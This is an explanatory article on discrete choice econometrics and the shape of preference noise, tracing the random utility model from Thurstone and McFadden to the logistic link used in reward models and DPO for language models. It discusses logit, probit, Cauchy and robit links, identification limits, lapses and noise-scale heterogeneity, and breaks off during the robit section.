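# What discrete choice econometrics shows about the shape of human preference noise

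## What is preference noise, and how do choice models represent it?

Preference noise is the variation in people's choices that the measured merits of the options don't explain. For example, a commuter may take the train on Monday and drive on Tuesday, even though the fare and timetable haven't changed. Two shoppers with the same income may choose differently between the same two kettles. Economists, psychologists and transport planners usually model such choices with a systematic part, which depends on things they can measure, and a random part, which covers everything else. They have to assume something about how the random part behaves, and most have made the same assumption for about fifty years, largely because it keeps the arithmetic easy.

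The assumption is now also used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Companies that build these models ask people, called annotators, to pick the better of two responses, and then train the models on those picks. The usual training methods model these choices with the same formula that transport planners apply to commuters.

The framework behind the formula is the random utility model. A person attaches a number, the utility, to each option and picks the option with the highest number. The utility of an option is

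$$U = V + \varepsilon$$

where V is the systematic utility, which the analyst explains from measured features, and ε is the error term. With two options, A and B, let the utility gap be $d = V_A - V_B$. The person picks A whenever $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than d, so the probability of picking A is $F(d)$, where F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors. F is the link function: it turns a utility gap into a choice probability. For choices between pairs, any claim about the shape of the noise comes down to a claim about F.

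### From Thurstone to McFadden

The model began in the psychology laboratory. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two weights, or the same two samples of handwriting, on different occasions gives different verdicts. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes on the observer fluctuates around a most common value. In the full form of the law, the distance between two specimens on the psychological scale is

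$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of judgments in favour of specimen 1, the two σ's are the spreads of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between them. The impressions can be correlated because a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, while contrast between the specimens pushes the impressions apart.

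Thurstone then simplified the law in stages. The simplest version, Case V, gives every specimen the same spread and sets the correlation to zero, which leaves $S_1 - S_2 = 1.414\,x_{12}$ in units of that spread. If 73% of judgments favour the first specimen, the two lie about 0.87 units apart. Thurstone thought this good enough for rough work but expected the version with unequal spreads to be the most useful. Later researchers mostly assumed equal spreads, and much of the evidence on unequal noise amounts to a return to the full law.

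Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing of specimens that makes the fluctuations normal, so the normal shape was true by definition for a single specimen. But the same spacing should also give normal fluctuations for neighbouring specimens, and Thurstone argued that only one form of distribution could meet this requirement. Thurstone wrote that a demonstration would be perhaps "the most fundamental discovery that has been made in the field", but did not have one and relied instead on the normal curve's close fit to the data.

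In 1959 Duncan Luce derived choice probabilities from an axiom, without assuming random errors. According to *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), he postulated that the odds between two options stay the same when other options join the menu. If people pick tea over coffee two times to one, they should still do so when cocoa is added. The axiom implies that every option has a positive weight and that its choice probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In 1960 Jacob Marschak, partly in joint work with H. D. Block, introduced economists to the work of Thurstone and Luce and proved that every model of Luce's kind can be derived from some random utility model. The proof did not construct the errors, but A. Marley supplied a construction. Daniel McFadden then showed that independent errors with a common distribution produce Luce's formula if and only if that distribution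 is the Gumbel.

McFadden circulated the result in November 1972 as a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and published it in 1974. In a footnote to the 1976 survey, he traces it to a practical problem, Phoebe Cottingham's question of how to analyse decisions on highway routes, and mentions a program for estimating the model that dates from 1965.

### Why Gumbel errors give a logistic curve

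A standard Gumbel error falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The distribution has a longer tail on the right, a mean of about 0.58, and a variance of $\pi^2/6$.

Give A and B one independent Gumbel error each, and suppose for a moment that the error on A equals some number t. The person picks A if the error on B falls below $t + d$, which happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Since t could have been anything, the next step averages over all its values, each weighted by the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$:

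$$P(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(t+d)}\right)\, e^{-t}\exp\!\left(-e^{-t}\right)dt$$

Because $e^{-(t+d)} = e^{-t}e^{-d}$, the two double exponentials merge into one:

$$P(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\!\left(-e^{-t}\,(1+e^{-d})\right)dt$$

Substituting $u = e^{-t}$ leaves an ordinary exponential integral:

$$P(A) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

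This is the logistic function, and the corresponding choice model is the logit. The Gumbel's skew cancels when one error is subtracted from the other, so the curve is symmetric, with a gap of 1 giving 73% and a gap of −1 giving 27%. A mirror-image Gumbel would give the same curve, which suggests that choices between two options reveal little about the separate errors.

For choices between two options, the logit has an older name, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that an option wins as its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The two formulas coincide when each option's systematic utility is the logarithm of its weight and the errors are Gumbel, a link that Li and Xu (2026) trace in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*.

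With more than two options, the economist James Heckman's lecture notes point to a second property of the Gumbel. In addition to the logistic difference, Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, lists the fact that the largest of several Gumbel variables is again a Gumbel variable. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, uses this to avoid a new integral. To choose option i, a person must prefer it to the best of its rivals. The utility of that best rival is Gumbel, with a systematic part equal to

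$$V^* = \ln \sum_{j \ne i} e^{V_j}$$

so the whole problem shrinks to a pair, i against the best rival, and the logistic curve applies. A line of algebra then gives the logit formula:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

If three options have systematic utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the best rival of the first has a systematic utility of $V^* = \ln(e + 1) = 1.31$. The first option's lead is therefore 0.69, which the logistic curve converts to a 67% chance of being chosen. The other two options have chances of 24% and 9%. The shortcut works only if every error has the same spread, because otherwise the maximum is no longer Gumbel.

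The logit model also assumes that errors are independent across options, which is a well-known weakness. McFadden imagines people who are evenly divided between a bicycle and a pony. If a second bicycle that differs only in colour is added, we would expect half of them to still want the pony, but the logit formula gives each option a one-third share. Whatever makes a person like one bicycle also makes them like the other, so the errors for the two bicycles are correlated, which the formula doesn't allow.

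The probit model replaces the Gumbel with the normal distribution. If each error has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent errors is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and

$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's Case V. The largest of several normal variables is not normal, so with many options the probit has no short formula. McFadden wrote in 1976 that the numerical work was costly with four or five options and prohibitive beyond that, which does a lot to explain why the logit won. For pairs the argument has no force, because both models are then a single curve that any statistics program can evaluate.

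McFadden points out that any cumulative distribution can serve as the link for choices between two options, and gives the example of the Cauchy distribution, which researchers had tried as early as 1910. The Cauchy has heavy tails, so very large errors are much more common than under a normal or logistic curve. The figures below come from the normal, logistic and Cauchy formulas, with each curve scaled so that a gap of 1 gives the same probability in all three.

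| Utility gap | Probit | Logit | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 88.1% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 92.9% |

Near the middle, the probit and logit curves are almost the same, and it would take a great many choices to tell them apart there. They differ much more at a gap of 5, where a person picks the worse option about once in 970 choices under the probit, once in 150 under the logit, and once in 14 under the Cauchy.

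### The noise scale

So far the Gumbel errors have had a fixed spread. Multiply them by a number s, the noise scale, and the logistic curve becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/s}}$$

With a gap of 1 and a scale of 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time. Doubling the scale to 2 lowers this to 62%, and halving it to 0.5 raises it to 88%. As the scale grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. As the scale shrinks toward zero, the chance of picking the better option approaches 100%, however small the gap.

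The curve depends only on the ratio d/s. A gap of 2 with a scale of 2 gives 73%, the same as a gap of 1 with a scale of 1. Doubling all the utilities along with the scale leaves the probabilities for every other pair of options unchanged too. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire explain in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions* that a choice depends only on which utility is higher, and multiplying all the utilities (errors included) by the same positive number never changes their order. Analysts therefore cannot infer the absolute size of either the utilities or the noise from choices, so they set the scale to 1 and measure utility in units of noise. Bierlaire also warns that a scale the data cannot identify still exists, and that people who apply the model later should remember it.

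The rescaling leaves some quantities unchanged. The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* gives the example of a traveller who loses 1.5 units of utility per hour of travel and 0.05 per dollar spent. This traveller would therefore pay up to $30, the ratio of the two numbers, to save an hour. Doubling both numbers and the noise scale doesn't change this amount.

Fitted utilities are harder to compare between people. Suppose they are twice as large in one group as in another. The first group may care twice as much about the options, or it may choose with half the noise, and both explanations predict exactly the same choices. Setting the scale to 1 for both groups assumes the first explanation without evidence.

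### Four sources of noise

The error term is a container, and at least four different things go into it.

The error in a choice model has several sources. One is unmeasured features. If an analyst records fares and travel times but not the view from the window, the choices of a traveller who likes the view will look random. Differences between people also end up in the error. If some travellers hate changing trains and others hardly mind, a model with one average dislike of changes treats each person's departure from the average as noise. A third source, which Thurstone studied, is inconsistency within a person, who may face the same pair twice and answer differently. The last is recording mistakes, such as a misread form or a slip of the finger. A choice made without regard to the options is called a lapse (economists say "tremble").

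Economists have traditionally tended to attribute preference noise to the analyst's ignorance. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire cite Charles Manski's 1977 list of its sources: unobserved attributes of the options, unobserved characteristics of the person, measurement errors, and the use of proxy variables. The list omits the person's own inconsistency because this tradition assumes that the person discriminates perfectly between options and only the analyst lacks information.

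The two views lead to the same formula. McFadden notes that the choices of one person who draws a new utility function each time are formally equivalent to the choices an analyst would observe by drawing people at random from a population with fixed but differing tastes and asking each of them once. This appealed to economists because it let them use Thurstone's mathematics while still assuming that consumers are rational. Thurstone had already extended his method from one observer to a group, and considered this safe for practical purposes as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen.

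Asking people to make the same choice again can distinguish stable differences between people from randomness within each person, which a single round of choices cannot. Suppose 73% of 1,000 people choose A over B. At one extreme, 730 of them always prefer A and 270 always prefer B, so everyone repeats their answer when asked again. At the other extreme, all 1,000 are alike and each picks A independently with probability 0.73 on every occasion, so only about 61% give the same answer twice (0.73² + 0.27²).

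Unlike errors from the other sources, errors from lapses don't disappear as the gap between the options grows. If a person answers at random in 4% of choices, they will pick the worse option in at least 2% of cases even when the gap is enormous, whereas under a pure logit the error rate keeps falling towards zero. In a data set that records only the choices, a small share of lapses can easily look like heavy tails.

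### Where the choices come from

How much each source contributes depends on how the researcher gathered the choices. The economic evidence comes in three kinds.

Observed choices are ones people actually made, such as the trips they took or the goods they bought. *Discrete choice models* uses records of travel between Toronto and Montreal in 1989, with 2,779 cases in which train, plane, bus and car were all available. One traveller took a 56-minute flight for $142.80 when a five-hour bus trip cost $27.52. The data include the traveller's income and the frequency of each service, but not whether an employer paid for the ticket. Unmeasured features like this can be a large part of the error in observed choices, and researchers can rarely put the same traveller in the same situation twice.

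In survey choices, which the literature calls stated preferences, the researcher invents the options. The same chapter includes a 1987 Dutch survey that produced 2,929 choices. Each respondent faced up to 16 scenarios, each offering two train journeys that differed in price, travel time, number of changes and comfort. Respondents saw the features that the analyst later put into the model, so less is hidden from the analyst, though respondents didn't have to take the journeys they chose. Each person also gave several answers, so the analyst can separate differences between people from the remaining noise.

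In laboratory lottery experiments, subjects choose between options such as $8 for certain and an even chance of $20 or nothing, usually knowing that the experimenter will pay out on one of their choices. Lotteries give the clearest view of inconsistency within a person because the prizes and odds describe each option completely and the experimenter can repeat the same pair later.

An annotator's task resembles the survey in form. The annotator reads a prompt (the user's request) and two responses, and marks the better one. The responses can be long, and they differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else, rather than in four known attributes that a designer has varied. The annotator therefore has to notice the differences before weighing them. Often only one person or a handful of people judge each pair, and each does so only once, so the judgments mix all four sources of noise. Researchers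 have directly measured how often annotators agree with each other and with themselves, and a later section covers their results.

### The same curve in reward models and DPO

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard way of training a language model on such choices, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on good demonstrations. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score each response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for changing too much in the process.

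The noise assumption enters at the second stage. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the reward model takes the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the score in place of systematic utility. Training searches for the scores that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the annotators' actual picks. A pick assigned a probability of 73% adds −0.31 to the sum, and a pick assigned 0.7% adds −5. An economist fitting a logit to the Dutch train survey does the same calculation, but uses a weighted sum of price, time, changes and comfort instead of the reward model's neural network.

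Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model but keeps the curve. Raheja and Pochhi set out the steps. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the language model produces response y, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the same probability before this training, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting. The language model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty satisfies

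$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry curve gives each pick a probability that depends only on the language model. DPO trains the model to make the annotators' picks probable. Some later methods drop the curve, such as identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss with a target margin, partly because DPO tends to overfit when preferences are close to deterministic.

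The reward model's formula and DPO's both omit the noise scale, which fixes it at 1 for every annotator, prompt and time of day. If the scale s were written back in, the DPO curve would contain β/s instead of β. A noisier annotator therefore calls for a smaller β, and using a single β for the whole data set treats everyone in it as having the same noise scale. A specialist who checks each line of a proof gets the same logistic curve as a tired annotator on the last task of a shift.

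## How much can choices reveal about the shape of the error?

The data contain only choices, so an analyst who doubts the logistic curve has to infer the shape of the errors from them. Some error distributions lead to exactly the same choice probabilities, and others lead to probabilities so similar that few surveys are large enough to tell them apart. How much the analyst can learn depends mainly on how many options people compare and how large the utility gaps are.

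### Pairs conceal skewed errors

If the errors on A and B are independent and come from the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, however skewed each error is. This is because swapping the two errors turns $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ into $\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B$ without changing its distribution. The choice depends on the errors only through this difference, so the link function satisfies $F(-d) = 1 - F(d)$.

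Exponential errors make a good test, since they are very lopsided. They never fall below zero, and they exceed a positive number x with probability $e^{-x}$. Let A lead by d. If the error on A is t, B wins only if its own error exceeds $t + d$. Averaging over t, as in the Gumbel derivation, gives

$$P(B) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-(t+d)}\, e^{-t}\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-d}$$

If B leads, the same formula gives A's chance of winning. The difference between the errors therefore has a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study this model alongside the Gumbel one and describe its choice curve as heavier-tailed. If the two curves are scaled to agree at a gap of 1, people pick the worse option at a gap of 5 about once in 44 choices under the Laplace curve and once in 150 under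 the logit.

So pairwise choices can distinguish exponential errors from Gumbel errors, but they can't show that either is skewed. Yellott (1977) notes in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that the Gumbel and its mirror image, which has its long tail on the left, are not the only errors that give an exact logistic curve. R. G. Laha constructed another in 1964, but the formula for its characteristic function (a transform that identifies a distribution) takes up at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on that distribution.

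The normal distribution is the one known exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent errors is normal, each error must be normal too. Thurstone had apparently assumed this in 1927. Yellott points out that if Thurstone had started with almost any other distribution, the same assumption would have been either wrong or still an open question.

Even the exception holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose a person's mood adds the same random amount to the utility of every option. This doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the choice stays the same whatever distribution the mood term has. Yellott concludes that without independence, the shape of the errors cannot be identified from choices.

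The same pair curve can come from a process in which the person never compares utilities. In Dawkins's 1969 threshold model, each option has a threshold, lower for better options, and the person's level of excitation fluctuates. If the excitation exceeds only one threshold, the person picks that option. If it exceeds both, the person picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the process starts again. Yellott shows that this model gives exactly the same pairwise probabilities as a random utility model with exponential errors.

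This matters when someone uses utilities fitted on pairs to predict a choice from a longer menu. A developer who only wants to fit pairwise judgments can mostly ignore it, because the reward model uses F and not the separate errors.

### A third option separates the Gumbel from its mirror image

Gumbel errors occasionally make an option seem much better than its systematic utility implies, while mirror-image Gumbel errors occasionally make it seem much worse. If options A, B and C have systematic utilities of 1, 0 and 0, then in paired choices A beats B 73.1% of the time under either distribution, and beats C equally often.

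When all three are on the menu, Gumbel errors give the logit formula, so A's chance is

$$P(A \text{ best}) = \frac{e}{e + 1 + 1} = 57.6\%$$

For the mirror image, it is easier to begin with the chance that A comes last. Reversing the sign of every utility turns mirror-image errors into ordinary Gumbel errors and turns the worst option into the best. The logit formula therefore applies to the worst option, with the signs reversed:

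$$P(A \text{ worst}) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + 1 + 1} = 15.5\%$$

A wins unless B or C beats it. Subtracting the two pairwise defeats removes the cases where both rivals beat A twice over, so these have to be added back once:

$$P(A \text{ best}) = 1 - 0.269 - 0.269 + 0.155 = 61.7\%$$

The four-point difference comes from how often both rivals beat A at once. Under the mirror image, A tends to lose because its own error is very bad, so both rivals usually beat it. Under the Gumbel, A more often loses because one rival's error is very good, and adding a second rival makes that more likely.

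McFadden showed that only the Gumbel distribution produces the logit formula, and Yellott proved that three options are enough to establish this. Three options are also enough to distinguish Dawkins's threshold model from a random utility model whose errors are independent and share a distribution. In Dawkins's model, a person picks the worst of three options only when the excitation clears all three thresholds, so the quality of the middle option doesn't affect how often the worst is chosen. In the random utility model, improving the middle option always takes some choices away from the worst.

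Two error distributions of different types can give the same probabilities for every choice among three options. Yellott conjectured in 1977 that this was impossible, but found a counterexample in a follow-up. Later work extended the construction to any number of options. The densities in these examples ripple up and down in a way that no analyst would propose. For familiar distributions such as the normal, gamma and Gumbel, three options are enough in principle to identify the type.

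Yellott also gave a reason other than convenience to prefer the Gumbel. Suppose a person is choosing between coffee, tea and milk. If the table held several identical servings of each drink instead of one, with the same number of each, the chance of taking coffee should presumably stay the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only the Gumbel guarantees this. I don't think this is a strong argument, though.

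Two indistinguishable cups of coffee, like McFadden's two bicycles, would surely share most of their error, so the result's assumption of independent errors is least plausible in this case.

### What rankings add

Rankings of three or more options contain the same kind of information. If a person uses the logit formula to pick the best option, and then the better of the remaining two, the rankings follow the pattern that Gumbel errors predict. Mirror-image errors predict the rankings of a person who uses the formula to pick the worst option first. When option A has a utility of 1 and the other two have utilities of 0, the two procedures rank A as follows:

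| Place of A | Gumbel errors | Mirror-image Gumbel errors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 57.6% | 61.7% |
| Middle | 31.0% | 22.7% |
| Last | 11.4% | 15.5% |

*Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) reports a computer search over all possible utilities for three options. The probability of any order never differed by more than 0.05 between the two procedures, which Yellott considered practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That judgment now seems too pessimistic. In the example, about 300 independent rankings would be enough to tell 31.0% from 22.7% with a 5% risk of error in either direction, provided that everyone has the same utilities. If people's utilities differ, the comparison is much harder to interpret.

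Yellott also proved that rankings are no better in principle than choices at separating models of this kind. If two models agree on choices from every subset of four options, they also agree on all 24 possible orders of those options. The advantage of a ranking is practical, since one answer covers several comparisons. An analyst who splits rankings into pairs and treats the pairs as separate judgments loses the information that distinguishes the Gumbel from its mirror image.

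### Curved utility can imitate a different error

So far the utilities have been treated as known. In practice the analyst has to estimate them from the same choices, which creates a second problem.

Suppose people choose between a train and a bus, and the railway varies its discount while the bus price stays fixed. Without a discount, they split evenly. As the discount rises, the train's share follows the logistic curve exactly, reaching 73.1% at $1, 88.1% at $2 and 99.3% at $5. One analyst concludes that the errors are Gumbel and that each dollar adds one unit of utility.

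Another analyst, who assumes the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve, can fit the same shares perfectly by letting utility accelerate. Compared with $1, $2 must then have 2.9 times the utility and $5 must have 54 times. That is an odd way to value money, but choices between the train and the bus can't rule it out. For any increasing link F and any smooth set of shares P(x), setting $V(x) = F^{-1}(P(x))$ gives a perfect fit.

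The tie breaks when people also compare the discounted options with each other, because utility gaps have to add up. If A leads B by one amount and B leads C by another, A must lead C by the sum. Two of the three pairwise shares therefore predict the third, and the prediction depends on the link:

$$P(A \succ C) = F\!\left(F^{-1}(P(A \succ B)) + F^{-1}(P(B \succ C))\right)$$

Under the logit, this means the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of nine to one and B beats C at the same odds, A should beat C at 81 to one. Under the Laplace curve, the chance that C beats A is twice the product of the chance that B beats A and the chance that C beats B. The table applies the formula to two cases.

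| Link function | A beats C if each step is 70% | A beats C if each step is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Probit | 85.3% | 99.5% |
| Logit | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Laplace | 82.0% | 98.0% |
| Cauchy | 80.8% | 94.9% |

Yellott's proof that the check works in general is short. Suppose two links, F and G, both reproduce every pairwise share. A pair with gap x under F then has gap $h(x) = G^{-1}(F(x))$ under G. Since gaps add up under both links,

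$$h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y)$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation, whose only continuous solutions are straight lines through the origin. So $h(x) = ax$, and the two links are the same curve on different scales. The proof uses gaps of every size, but real data allow only a limited number of checks. Three options give one check, and ten give 36, because ten options form 45 pairs but have only nine free gaps.

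*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the same argument to language models, as a step towards training them without a known link. The reward function there is a neural network that can take almost any shape, so its curvature could well offset a change in the assumed error shape. Kallus shows that this ambiguity disappears, up to scale, if prompts have at least three possible responses and the comparisons among them cover a rich enough range of reward gaps. If each prompt had only two possible responses, it would have a single gap and no others to add it to, so a sufficiently flexible reward function could absorb any change of link.

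The check also assumes that the noise scale is the same for every pair. Suppose the true link is logistic, and A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, but A and C are so different that people find them harder to compare. If the noise scale is about 50% larger for that pair, A beats C only 94.9% of the time, the same rate as under the Cauchy curve. An analyst who assumed equal noise would then wrongly conclude that the noise has heavy tails.

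Adding up does not determine the overall scale, which matters in some applications. Mikkola and colleagues aim to recover an expert's beliefs from judgments about which of two values is more likely. They take utility to be the logarithm of the expert's probability density. If an analyst assumes twice the true noise scale, the recovered density is proportional to the square of the true one, and the expert looks more certain than they are. Mikkola and colleagues note that exact recovery requires knowing both the family of the noise distribution and its scale.

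Another ambiguity remains whatever menu people choose from, because errors need not be added to utility. Transport researchers have derived choice models by giving utilities Weibull, Rayleigh, Pareto, exponential and Fréchet distributions. Brathwaite and Walker (2016), in *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice*, report that all these models keep the logit formula and only replace V with an increasing function S(V).

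For example, let utility be a positive $V$ multiplied by a Fréchet error, which has a heavy right tail. Taking logarithms doesn't change which option has the highest utility, and it turns the product into the sum $\ln V + \ln \varepsilon$. The logarithm of a Fréchet error is a Gumbel error, so choices follow an ordinary logit in $\ln V$.

Suppose an analyst studying choices between flats finds that the logarithm of floor space fits the data better than floor space itself. Extra space may bring diminishing returns, with Gumbel errors, or utility may be proportional to space, with heavy-tailed errors that scale with it. Both accounts predict the same choices from every menu, so the analyst needs something other than choice data to decide between them.

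### How many choices would separate logit from probit?

Even where two links differ in principle, the difference may be too small to detect. The best example is the field's oldest debate, between the normal and logistic links. A normal curve with a standard deviation of about 1.70 in logistic units stays within one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere.

Suppose people face the same gap again and again, and the analyst knows its size. Let p be the logit's prediction and q the probit's. For a 5% risk of error in either direction, the number of choices needed is roughly

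$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p(1-p)} + \sqrt{q(1-q)}\right)}{p - q}\right)^2$$

| Utility gap (logistic units) | Logit | Probit | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 24,000 |
| 3.5 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 2,900 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 1,600 |

The curves cross near a gap of 2.1, so no number of choices there can distinguish them. Choices at large gaps are much more informative because their outcomes are nearly certain, which makes a small difference between the curves stand out from the sampling noise.

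These numbers make the test look easier than it usually is, because an analyst rarely knows the utility gaps between options. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the logit predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time and the probit predicts 99.5%. An analyst who has to estimate the two 90% rates as well needs about 2,500 choices on each of the three pairs to tell the models apart.

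In 1967, Chambers and Cox studied how to tell a logistic curve from a normal one in experiments that record a yes-or-no response at three dose levels. They tested each curve against the other and worked out how to space the doses to help distinguish them. Even with this spacing, they needed about 1,000 observations for modest sensitivity.

More recent methods haven't improved much on this. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, describes a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi of five statistical criteria for choosing between the two models. None worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common, and two were effective when one outcome was much more common, though they still needed samples of at least 1,000. This fits the calculation above, since large gaps produce lopsided outcomes.

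In pairwise data, the choice between the Bradley–Terry (logit) and Thurstone (probit) models has hardly mattered in practice. Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, connected the two through a contest in which players score points at random and the first to reach r points wins. When r is 1, the winning probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, and as r grows they approach Thurstone's. In the title of a 1992 paper, Stern asked whether all such models are empirically equivalent. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) cites that paper, together with Chambers and Cox, for the observation that fitted logit and probit models are usually very similar. Yellott reported that the threshold model, the logit and the probit all fit Dawkins's own pairwise data very well.

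Some links are easier to tell apart. At a gap of 5, the Cauchy curve in the previous section's table gives 7% errors and the logit gives 0.7%, so a few hundred choices would be enough to detect the difference. The same is true of t-distributed errors with heavy enough tails.

Lapses are a bigger obstacle than sample size at large gaps. At a gap of 5, the probit predicts that people pick the worse option in 0.17% of choices, and the logit predicts 0.67%. If people who otherwise follow the probit answer at random in 1% of choices, half of those answers are wrong, and their error rate rises to 0.66%, close to the logit's prediction. A few careless clicks can therefore reverse the conclusion in the part of the curve that is informative about the error's shape.

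### Rejecting the logit doesn't identify its replacement

Even with enough data, a clear failure of the simple logit doesn't show that the errors aren't Gumbel. The model also assumes that everyone has the same utilities and the same noise scale, and either assumption may be wrong instead.

The mixed logit relaxes both. Each person still follows a logit, but the weights on price, time and so on vary across people, and the model averages the logit probabilities over that variation:

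$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{V_i(\beta)}}{\sum_j e^{V_j(\beta)}}\, f(\beta)\, d\beta$$

Here β stands for one person's weights and f for the distribution of those weights in the population. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (2000) that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

The argument for the theorem starts with any random utility model, whatever its errors. Given one draw of the errors, a person's utilities are fixed, and the person picks the option with the highest utility. Adding Gumbel errors with a tiny scale turns this choice into a logit that picks the same option almost every time. Averaging these logits over all the draws gives a mixed logit that nearly reproduces the original model, with the mixing distribution representing the original errors.

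The theorem requires the right variables and mixing distribution but doesn't supply either. Analysts usually choose a convenient distribution, such as the normal, and the resulting mixed logit can still fit badly.

Differences in noise scale between people can look like heavy-tailed noise, even when no individual's noise is heavy-tailed. Suppose everyone follows a logit, but half of the population has a noise scale of 0.5 and the other half has a scale of 2. At a gap of 1, 75.2% of choices go to the better option. A single logit that matches this share predicts an error rate of 0.4% at a gap of 5, but the population's actual error rate is 3.8%. Nearly all of these errors come from the noisier half.

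A good fit is ambiguous too. David Andrews and Colin Mallows showed in 1974 that the logistic distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads. A population in which everyone follows a probit therefore produces a perfect logistic curve if the noise scale varies across people in the right way. This population also passes the adding-up check if everyone has the same utilities.

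Repeated choices by the same people can distinguish these accounts. Suppose 10,000 people each make two separate choices with a gap of 5. In the population with two noise scales, about 29 people would pick the worse option both times. If everyone instead had the same heavy-tailed noise, with a fresh error for each choice and the error rate still at 3.8%, about 14 would.

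## Are large errors more common than logit and probit allow?

Several research teams have found that people make surprising choices more often than the probit allows. A choice is surprising here if its systematic utility is far below that of the best available option, such as walking for an hour when a bus would be much faster. In the best-documented case, a study of travel in London, surprising choices also seem to be more common than the logit allows. Whether the noise itself has heavy tails is much less clear, because lapses, recording mistakes and unmeasured differences between people also produce surprising choices.

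Researchers mostly use one of two models for choices with large errors. The robit model gives large errors a higher probability than logit and probit do, while the lapse model keeps an ordinary choice curve and adds a small share of answers that don't depend on the options.

### Robit: a noise scale that changes from choice to choice

The robit replaces the probit's normal errors with t-distributed ones. A t-distribution looks like a normal curve with fatter tails, which get fatter as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. At ν = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution. Dubey, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Continuous-Multinomial Response Model with a t-distributed Error Kernel*, note that it approximates the logistic distribution at about ν = 7 and the normal above ν = 30. An analyst can therefore estimate ν to see whether the errors are close to logistic or normal, or have much fatter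 tails than both.

There is a simple recipe for a t-distributed error. Draw a number q from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, divided by ν, so that q is 1 on average. Then draw a standard normal number z and set

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sigma z}{\sqrt{q}}$$

A small q makes a choice noisier. With two degrees of freedom, q falls below 0.1 in about 9.5% of choices, making the noise scale more than three times σ. It falls below 0.01 in 1% of choices, making the noise scale more than ten times σ. With thirty degrees of freedom, q is rarely far from 1.

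For two degrees of freedom the choice curve has a short formula. Let x be the utility gap divided by σ, where σ now refers to the difference between the two errors. Given q, the person follows a probit and picks the worse option with probability $\Phi(-x\sqrt{q})$. In this case q has the density $e^{-q}$, so averaging over it gives

$$P(\text{worse}) = \int_0^{\infty} \Phi(-x\sqrt{q})\, e^{-q}\, dq = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{x}{\sqrt{2 + x^2}}\right)$$

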